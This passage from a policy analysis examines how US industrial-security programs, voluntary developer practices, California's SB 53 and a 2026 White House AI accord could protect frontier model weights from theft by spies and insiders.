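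Inspections raise a constitutional issue. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter private work areas without the owner's consent, even though a statute authorized the inspections. A law on AI security could provide for administrative warrants, which do not require evidence of a crime.

*Greene* is a reason to write the vetting procedure into the statute. An engineer who fails a check might lose both the job and any chance of working on advanced models elsewhere, so the law should specify what evidence the government must disclose and who hears an appeal. It should also set a clear rule for foreign staff, because employers generally may not reject workers such as permanent residents over their citizenship unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

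*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the litigation risks of licensing AI models and classifying AI research. It concludes that the government must clearly define when developers gain a legal interest in their models, because due process protections depend on that interest. Exempting openly published models would reduce the risk of free speech challenges.

Congress would also have to keep the law in force. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security enforced security standards at high-risk chemical plants, whether or not they had federal contracts. The standards included checks of some workers and visitors against a terrorist watchlist. In July 2023 Congress let the program's authority expire, so the department could no longer require the plants to comply.

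## Can a company take part without a contract?

Without a new law, an AI developer with no classified contract can take part only by choice, and it has few ways to do so. The Department of Homeland Security can share classified cybersecurity information with companies that run critical infrastructure, and agencies can brief or clear individual employees. The Defense Department also has a voluntary threat-sharing program that no longer requires a facility clearance, but it accepts only defense contractors and sends classified data only to cleared ones. None of these arrangements requires a developer to protect its commercial model weights.

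| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What they receive | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's critical infrastructure program | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure with no other classified access | Classified cybersecurity information, which they may not store | Sign a security agreement, name a security contact and cooperate with oversight |
| Access for individuals | People an agency chooses | A classified briefing or a personnel clearance | Keep the information secret |
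| Defense Department threat-sharing program | Defense contractors with certain sensitive unclassified information on their systems | Unclassified threat data, plus classified data if the company has a Secret facility clearance | Sign an agreement and follow limits on using the data |

### Joining the Homeland Security program

The program comes from the Obama administration's Executive Order 13691 (2015), which let a Homeland Security cybersecurity center make voluntary agreements with information-sharing organizations. Companies form these organizations to warn one another about attacks. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether the organizations and their members qualify for any clearances they need.

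Under the implementing directive in the Code of Federal Regulations, the program is for companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. Section 2004.32(d) adds three conditions:

- The company does not need to store classified information.
- It has no other contract or agreement that already requires access to classified information.
- No agency has already found it eligible for access.

These conditions probably exclude several leading AI developers, because OpenAI, Google and the other companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks presumably have classified access already, at least through the legal entities that do the work. The program better suits a developer with no defense business.

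To join, a company has an authorized executive sign a security agreement with the Department of Homeland Security. The company also names a security point of contact, who must be eligible for access to classified information. This person keeps records on the eligibility of the company and its cleared employees, and reports that information to the department.

The contact has a smaller job than the facility security officer at an ordinary cleared company. Under section 117.22 of the NISP rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *DHS CCIPP*, Homeland Security oversees security and takes on responsibilities like those of a facility security officer. Participants must cooperate with its officials to make sure they comply with the rule.

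Section 117.22 does not list which of the rule's duties apply to participants. The requirements for safes and classified computer systems should have little effect, because participants do not store classified material. But a participant probably still needs an official in charge of insider threats. The directive's definition of key managers replaces the senior management official with the signing executive and the security officer with the contact, but it does not replace the insider-threat official. That official's program would cover only cleared employees, as at any other company in the NISP.

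Participants might receive information on the methods a foreign intelligence service uses to break into data centers. Since the company cannot store this information, employees would normally have to go to a government site to read it or be briefed on it.

Section 117.6(f) of the Department of Defense's rule lets Homeland Security inspect programs and facilities that involve access to this information. However, section 8(b) of the 2015 order gives agencies no additional authority to regulate the security of critical infrastructure. Homeland Security could check how a developer's security chief handled a classified warning, but it could not rely on the order to make the developer better protect its model weights.

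### Foreign-owned participants

The program's rules on foreign ownership can be more flexible than those in the rest of the NISP. Under section 2004.34(e) of the directive, Homeland Security may sponsor a US company that is under foreign ownership, control or influence if the Secretary first proposes safeguards to the other four cognizant security agencies. The government must be able to release the information to the foreign country involved, and none of it may be classified under the Atomic Energy Act. The safeguards also must not interfere with the company's duties under other agencies' rules, such as the State Department's controls on arms exports.

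If another agency objects, the Secretary can ask the President's national security adviser to decide. A data center company owned by a Canadian pension fund could therefore receive warnings about hackers even if an agency had doubts about its owner.

### Why this is not a facility clearance

A participant's eligibility covers only information that Homeland Security shares under this program. Section 117.9(a) of the NISP rule makes an exception for the program in its facility clearance requirements. Homeland Security also records a participant's status under a separate name, "critical infrastructure entity eligibility status".

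The most natural reading of the directive is that the Defense Department must not accept this status as a facility clearance, though the directive does not say so outright. The program is only for companies with no other classified agreements, so a participant that won a classified Pentagon contract would no longer qualify. The preamble to the proposed directive in the Federal Register (2017) also explains that the agencies have separate legal authorities, so one may not always accept another's decision about a company.

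A participant that won such a contract would therefore need a facility clearance from DCSA, and a sponsor would have to request it because the company could not apply for its own. The process might be somewhat shorter than usual, because agencies are not supposed to repeat one another's work on a company's eligibility, and under section 2004.36(c) they accept one another's clearances for individual employees. The executive who signed the Homeland Security agreement might not need a new investigation, even though the company would need a new eligibility decision.

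### Are AI developers critical infrastructure?

The directive defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. For the list of sectors, it refers to Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013, which has 16, including energy, financial services, communications and information technology, but no separate sector for AI or data centers. President Biden replaced the 2013 directive in April 2024 with a memorandum that kept the same 16 sectors.

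An AI developer could plausibly belong to the information technology sector, which includes companies that provide software and online services, but its own systems must also be vital. A developer whose model helps hospitals and banks run their daily operations has a better claim to meeting that requirement than one whose customers mainly use its model to draft emails.

The definition also concerns systems that stop working. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original running, so the risk of theft does not by itself make the weights critical infrastructure. A developer would do better to argue that many essential services would fail if its model went offline.

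Large data centers have a stronger case, especially if they also run computer systems for banks, utilities or government agencies. However, many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. The cloud company would then own and operate the building, and Homeland Security might admit it without admitting the developer. The developer could reply that it operates a virtual system inside the building, which the definition also covers.

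AI companies could form their own information-sharing organization, because the 2015 order allows such groups to organize around a sector, a region or "any other affinity". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center of this kind for AI security, led by Homeland Security. Membership might not be enough for classified access, because the order's provision on clearances covers members of these groups generally, but the later directive describes the program as being for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

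It is unclear whether any AI developer has joined the program. Under the directive, Homeland Security answers questions from contracting agencies and companies about a participant's status, where the law allows, but it does not have to publish a list of participants. The CSIS proposal to designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure suggests that their position is not yet settled.

### Briefings and clearances for individuals

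When an agency gives a chosen individual access to classified information, it does so outside the NISP, under authorities that include the Atomic Energy Act and Executive Order 12968, which governs personnel clearances.

Sometimes access lasts for only one briefing. Reuters reported in 2013 that the FBI had given scores of bank executives temporary clearances to attend a classified video conference at FBI offices around the country. The briefing covered who was behind a long series of attacks on banks' websites. The FBI could do the same for the security chiefs of AI developers.

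Executive Order 13526, the President's classification order, separately allows an agency head to disclose classified information in an emergency to people who are not otherwise eligible. The disclosure must be necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, and the information stays classified. An agency might use this power if it learned that someone was about to use a stolen model to attack a power grid and only the developer's engineers knew how to stop it.

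For longer-term access, Homeland Security runs a clearance program under Executive Order 13549 of 2010 for people outside the federal government. The federal law on these clearances, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers representatives of industry councils and information-sharing organizations, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and "any other person that the Secretary ...". The Secretary could therefore clear an AI developer's security chief without deciding whether the developer counts as critical infrastructure.

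In March 2025, Homeland Security ended the advisory council through which companies and agencies worked together on infrastructure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*, an archived page from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The department is setting up a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, as SC Media's *DHS revives critical infrastructure cybersecurity information sharing program* reports. A seat on an industry council might help someone qualify for a clearance, but it does not grant one.

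A cleared person has to protect classified information, even from colleagues. Suppose an agency tells a developer's security chief, in a classified briefing, that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of the company's engineers. The security chief could not pass the warning to an uncleared chief executive without the agency's permission. The briefing would not give the company any new duty to monitor the engineer or restrict access to its model weights.

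### Protection through a security provider

A company can also benefit from classified information that none of its employees see. Under an earlier Homeland Security program, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the government gives classified threat data to commercial security firms, which use it to protect their customers. For example, a firm might block connections to a website that the government secretly knows to be malicious.

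In February 2013, President Obama ordered the program's expansion to all critical infrastructure sectors (Federal Register, 2013). The program is voluntary, and eligible infrastructure companies can also receive the data directly. If a developer buys the service from a provider, the provider must protect the classified data. The developer's weights remain unclassified, and the developer does not need a facility clearance just to be a customer.

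### The Defense Department's threat-sharing program

The Defense Department's program helps contractors protect its information on their unclassified systems. The eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015) contains the program's rules. When the program began in 2012, only cleared defense contractors that could store classified information could join. The department has since expanded the program twice.

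| Year | Who could join | Estimated number eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cleared defense contractors able to store classified information | 2,650 |
| 2015 | Cleared defense contractors, with or without storage | 8,500, rising to 12,000 by 2022 |
| 2024 | Any defense contractor with a system that handles covered defense information | Up to 80,000 |

Covered defense information is sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data with a military use. It must come from the department or be part of the contractor's work for the department. The estimate of 80,000 contractors is a maximum, because it counts those whose agreements include the department's cyber reporting clause, and some of them may never handle this information.

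A "contractor" here is any person or organization outside the government that has agreed, under any type of agreement, to do research for the Pentagon or supply it with goods or services. An AI developer could qualify through an unclassified prototype agreement if the Pentagon gave it controlled technical data to work with. A developer with no Pentagon agreement cannot join, and one that only sells the Pentagon ordinary chatbot subscriptions might have no system that qualifies.

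Few eligible companies have taken part. In its proposal for the latest expansion, the Department of Defense (2023) counted about 1,000 participants, roughly 8 percent of those eligible at the time. Annual applications rose from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, but 45 percent of the 2022 applications came from contractors that did not qualify. The department forecast that the expanded program would grow to about 8,000 participants over nine years.

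The department cited this demand as a reason to expand the program, which it described as a source of threat information that contractors cannot get elsewhere. It gave no figures on whether participants suffer fewer successful attacks. The growth in applications shows that contractors want the information, but it is weak evidence that the program makes them more secure.

### What participants receive and what they owe

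Participants receive threat reports, advice on stopping attacks, and meetings with analysts from the department's Cyber Crime Center. The center removes identifying details from companies' reports before sharing findings with other participants. To receive classified data electronically, a company needs a facility clearance at the Secret level or higher, approved storage, and an account for secure communications equipment. The 2024 expansion therefore gave uncleared developers access to the program but not to its classified data feed.

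Each participant signs a standard agreement and gives the government details of its contacts, including their citizenship. Under section 236.5 of the eCFR, the participant may share the government's information only with US citizens inside the company who need it, unless the department allows otherwise. It also may not sell the information or build it into its products, so an AI developer could not use the threat reports to train a commercial cybersecurity model.

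A participant also needs written permission to use the department's threat data on anything other than US-based systems that handle covered defense information or provide critical support for military operations. A developer that keeps its commercial weights on a separate network would therefore need permission to use the data to defend that network.

Participants do not have to change their systems in response to anything they learn, and they can leave at any time. They must still protect the information they received, and the government can require them to return or destroy it.

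Contractors must also report certain cyber incidents, whether or not they join. Under section 236.4, they have 72 hours from discovery to report an incident that affects covered defense information, a system that handles it, or their ability to provide critical military support. They must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department access for forensic analysis if it asks.

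This duty could extend an investigation to the servers that hold a developer's commercial weights. If hackers enter through a system with defense information, the developer must also examine other systems on its network that they may have reached. But that search is meant to find out whether the hackers took defense information. If they stole only commercial weights from a separate network, section 236.4 would encourage but not require the developer to tell the department.

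## What would voluntary participation accomplish?

An AI developer that voluntarily followed the program's requirements could make its model weights harder to steal. It could also apply some of those requirements to far more of its staff than the program does. But it could not replicate the government's background investigations, threat intelligence or power to punish, and its promises would be enforceable only to the extent that a contract or law made them so.

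Copying the National Industrial Security Program's duties is different from joining an existing arrangement such as Homeland Security's critical infrastructure program, which protects only the information the government shares.

### Which duties a developer could copy

| Duty | What the developer would need | What it could do for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer | Nothing from the government | Makes one person answerable for every copy |
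| Insider-threat program | Nothing from the government | Covers everyone who can copy the weights, cleared or not |
| Need-to-know access | Nothing from the government | Reduces the number of people and systems that can read the files |
| Background investigations | Government help, for anything beyond private screening | May reveal ties to a foreign intelligence service |
| Personnel clearances | A government decision and a need for classified access | Very little, because a clearance does not control access to unclassified files |
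| Official inspection | An agency willing to inspect, and an agreement on terms | Gives an outside check on the company's controls |
| Classified threat briefings | An agency willing to share, and staff it will brief | Warns of methods that spies are using |
| Foreign-ownership limits | A penalty for breaking them | Keeps an investor away from the weights |
| Reports of thefts and suspicious contacts | A penalty for staying silent | Lets officials investigate and warn other developers |

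Limiting access by need to know is probably the most useful duty to copy. In the program, a cleared person may see classified information only if their work requires it. For weights, the same rule would mean that people who only need to use a model can't copy it. A researcher who studies how a model answers chemistry questions can send it questions through an internal service, while the weights stay on servers the researcher cannot read. A few engineers have to maintain those servers, and the company could require two of them to approve any copy.

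A developer would also protect its weights better by writing its own insider-threat program. The program the NISP rule requires covers only cleared personnel, while a developer's own can start from the list of people with access to the weights. If someone who has just resigned begins downloading saved versions of a model at 2 a.m., the same investigator should learn of both the resignation and the downloads.

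A security officer whom a company appoints voluntarily is in a weaker position than one at a cleared company. If the chief executive overrules the voluntary appointee to meet a launch date, the appointee has no DCSA representative to call.

### Where the government has to help

Private screeners can check a job applicant's work history and criminal record and look for the applicant's name on sanctions lists, but they cannot search intelligence files. Just Security suggests that developers screen the few employees who can move raw model weights by adapting the government's guidelines for clearance decisions, which consider matters such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. Developers would also give these employees a detailed questionnaire and vet them continuously.

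California's law on outside background checks makes this harder. An employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the person's authorization, and the employee has the right to request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

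The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, may offer a way around the problem. According to Just Security, it lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help that defense, energy and intelligence agencies may give willing AI companies. The government could keep the sensitive findings and give the developer only a recommendation about access. This would not require a facility clearance for the developer or personnel clearances for its engineers.

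An engineer could then lose access to the weights because of evidence that neither the engineer nor the employer has seen. That is close to what happened to William Greene in the 1950s, except that the company would make the final decision and could more easily claim it was a private one. A fair scheme would need a way to challenge a mistaken recommendation.

Only the government can also supply its intelligence about threats. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) say agencies and developers could share information without new mandatory standards. They also suggest wider access to government vetting and penetration testing, in which authorized experts try to break in. They expect this cooperation to strengthen protection in particular areas, but less than comprehensive standards would. A warning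 that spies are exploiting a certain network device protects the weights only if the developer fixes or replaces the device.

Developers asked for this kind of help in 2025. In January, OpenAI asked the government in a policy paper to share national security information with AI companies, including briefings on threats to the industry. In March, Anthropic urged the White House to set up classified and unclassified channels between AI developers and intelligence agencies, and to speed up clearances for industry staff. The government could grant these requests without inspecting how either company stores its commercial weights.

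Official inspection is harder to get because DCSA already has too few inspectors for the companies it must review and has no mandate to inspect commercial model weights. A developer could instead invite another agency to test its defenses under a written agreement, or hire a private firm. A private firm may be very good, but it will not know the attack methods that the government keeps secret, and it depends on the developer for its fee.

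### Duties that need a sanction

A developer's board can resolve that a foreign investor will never have access to the model weights. A cleared company that breaks such a commitment risks its clearance and its classified contracts. An uncleared developer risks much less, and its board could repeal the resolution if the investor offered more money. The limit would be firmer if the developer wrote it into the investment contract and gave another shareholder the right to enforce it.

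Voluntary reporting has a similar weakness. A developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, since the news could frighten customers and bring lawsuits. Cleared companies have those reasons too, yet they report most of the security violations that DCSA records. This suggests that a duty to report, with consequences for breaking it, gets companies to report, although nobody knows how many violations they failed to report.

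### Does the program itself prevent theft?

Copying the program makes sense only if it works, and there is little evidence either way. GAO and DCSA count inspections, violations and vulnerabilities but have no measure of thefts prevented.

The best sign that inspections help is DCSA officials' estimate that they find more vulnerabilities the longer a review is delayed. But DCSA conducts the reviews itself, and the facilities that wait longest may differ from the rest in other ways. Almost all reviewed companies receive satisfactory ratings, but these are hard to interpret when DCSA misses so many of its required inspections. The shortfall dates back to at least fiscal year 2016, when DCSA's predecessor left about 60 percent of cleared facilities unreviewed, according to a 2018 GAO report.

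Some of the worst known leaks came from people the program had cleared. Edward Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a cleared contractor, when he copied a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. Harold Martin, who also worked for Booz Allen, pleaded guilty in 2019 after taking secret government material home over about two decades. Both men had Top Secret clearances. The program did not require contractors to have insider-threat programs until 2016, so these cases are better evidence about vetting than about monitoring.

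Hackers have also bypassed the program by stealing information it does not cover. In early 2018, hackers whom US officials linked to the Chinese government stole 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor. The data was highly sensitive, but the contractor kept it on an unclassified network, where a developer would also normally keep commercial weights.

These cases do not prove that the program fails, since successful thefts become public and abandoned attempts usually don't. Separating classified networks from the internet must also stop many remote attacks. An AI developer would find this protection hardest to copy because a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. The developer can restrict what leaves the servers that hold the weights but cannot disconnect them completely.

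### RAND's comparison of voluntary and mandatory rules

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in existing US security regimes, including the NISP and the rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants, health records and payment cards. They count seven regimes, although their overview lists eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. From the regimes and interviews, they developed four approaches to AI security and rated each one.

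| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet standards, with inspections and penalties | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers meet standards in order to sell to agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies developers that pass an outside audit | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
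| Self-regulation with government cooperation | Developers choose their own practices and accept help in particular areas | Low | Low | Light |

A developer that adopts NISP duties on its own belongs in the bottom row. The rating there is low because it covers the whole industry, and other developers are likely to do little. One determined company could do much better.

Mitch and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgment, not on measured results. They acknowledge that public data on covered companies' security is too limited to show which approach protects best. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration was arriving.

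Their case studies give reasons for caution about the top row too. The number of federal investigators enforcing health-privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and was at one point as low as 60, while complaints and breaches increased sharply. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. A law on model weights could be neglected in the same way, so a "high" rating depends on Congress paying for enough competent inspectors.

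The RAND study also explains why the NISP is an awkward template for securing model weights. It distinguishes regimes that prevent catastrophes, such as those for nuclear and chemical plants, from regimes that protect government data in private hands. The NISP is the second kind. It can rely on companies wanting access to the data, and a company that finds the rules too expensive can give up that access. A dangerous commercial model puts the public at risk whether or not its developer wants anything from the government.

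### What could make a promise binding

A developer could sign a contract with an agency promising that only ten named engineers will be able to copy its model weights. If it broke the promise, the agency could end the contract or seek damages. A company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of an important security term also risks a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms.

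The same promise would have less force in an unpaid testing agreement, because the agency would have no payment to withhold and would struggle to show a financial loss.

Under deceptive-practice law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, including about security. In 2020 it alleged that the video-meeting company Zoom had overstated its encryption. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security program with outside assessments every two years. An AI developer could face a similar case if it advertised that two people must approve every copy of its weights but then let engineers copy them freely.

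The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to matter to customers. A bank that trains its own version of a model might well care who can copy the weights, but someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday messages probably doesn't. A vague claim of "world-class security" would be hard to disprove. The law also doesn't stop a developer from openly abandoning a promise for the future.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. That is sensible legal advice, but it could lead developers to promise less.

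California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to turning a developer's own security promises into legal duties. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, including by insiders. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

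The company still chooses its practices under SB 53. The law requires it to vet everyone who can copy weights only if its framework includes that vetting. The company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so it might never have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

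Much therefore depends on how strictly officials read the frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

An outside auditor can check whether a developer does what it promised, but usually cannot force it to improve. The audit contract determines how useful the check is. An auditor who may test the servers, interview engineers and report serious failures to a government agency is much more useful than one who reads the company's policies and reports privately to the manager who wrote them.

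### The White House Accord as a test

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) made voluntary promises with specific dates when they signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

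- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord's structure resembles parts of the NISP, which also has self-inspections, outside reviews and a senior official responsible for the results. But the Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

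The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. They did not agree on a date for the auditors to finish.

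The terms that Mascellino describes do not include protecting weights from theft. The Accord's cybersecurity terms address dangers that models may create. Companies are supposed to watch for models that could help with cyberattacks and make sure that their models do not break into other systems. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has the same emphasis, with controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A developer could satisfy all of these terms even if hundreds of its employees were able to copy its weights.

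In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, describes the companies' commitment more broadly, as one to stronger "internal security controls". The signatories could include theft in their standards. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices, which could later cover access to weights. But Nguyen expects that companies left to themselves will concentrate on three subjects, none of which is theft by a spy: whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and whether people can control it.

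The Accord's main weakness as a security measure is that companies can define the task themselves. A company could hire a respected auditor by December 31 and ask it to examine only the model's behavior. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, likewise objects that the Accord lets developers set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The task force has some informal power. The Director of National Intelligence and the FTC chairman lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so a company that falsely announced it had met a deadline would be misleading an official whose agency polices deception. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the companies have made no promise about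 weights that either official could enforce.

Nguyen expects the task force to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organization similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. He wants it to admit other members, including public-interest groups and government AI laboratories, and to work with a national laboratory on security priorities, which would make its standards more credible. But FINRA's main strength comes from the law, which generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join and lets FINRA fine them or expel them from the business. An AI organization without that legal backing would be closer to RAND's industry-led certification, which received medium-low ratings.

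### Are voluntary terms worth having?

The best reason for voluntary terms is speed. A developer can take copying rights away from 400 people this week, while a facility clearance may take months and a new law may take years. The developer also knows its own systems, so it can design controls for training clusters and saved model versions. The NISP rule's detailed provisions for safes and document markings would be of little use there.

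Voluntary practice can also prepare the industry for later rules. Electricity companies began developing common reliability standards after a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada. As Mitch and colleagues explain, some companies did not fully follow the voluntary standards, and the industry's own standards body asked for legal power to enforce them. Congress granted it in 2005, four decades after the first blackout and only after a much larger one in 2003. The government then had an experienced organization and a set of standards to build on.

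AI developers may not have a disaster as public as a blackout to prompt them, because a foreign state that copied a model's weights would have good reason to hide it.

A developer can drop its own voluntary vetting policy overnight, while withdrawing from DD Form 441 requires 30 days' notice. The pressure to drop the policy will be greatest when a rival is about to release a better model. Mitch and colleagues note that developers may have a reason to underinvest in security if they think their competitors are doing the same.

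Voluntary uptake is already uneven. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published security frameworks, but the RAND study found that the frameworks drew on different standards and set different thresholds for stronger protection. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers hold other developers' models, are not among the Accord's six signatories.

A foreign state that wants an advanced model does not need one from a particular developer. If four developers guard similar models well and a fifth does not, the state can steal the fifth developer's model. Uneven security still matters less for model weights than for a power grid in one respect, because a break-in at one developer does not automatically expose another's files.

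False assurance may be the most lasting harm. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check merchants' security missed known flaws, so merchants received certificates despite serious weaknesses. An AI developer could similarly advertise "NISP-level" protection after appointing a security officer and writing an insider-threat policy, although no official had vetted its engineers or tested its servers. That claim might mislead both customers and the members of Congress deciding whether to legislate.

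A developer can reduce that risk by publishing how many people can copy its weights, which threats its controls are meant to stop, and what its auditor was allowed to test. It could also put those terms in its California framework, where breaking them has legal consequences. Some details would help an attacker and should stay private, but a company that will not reveal even the scope of its audit is asking the public to take its security on trust.
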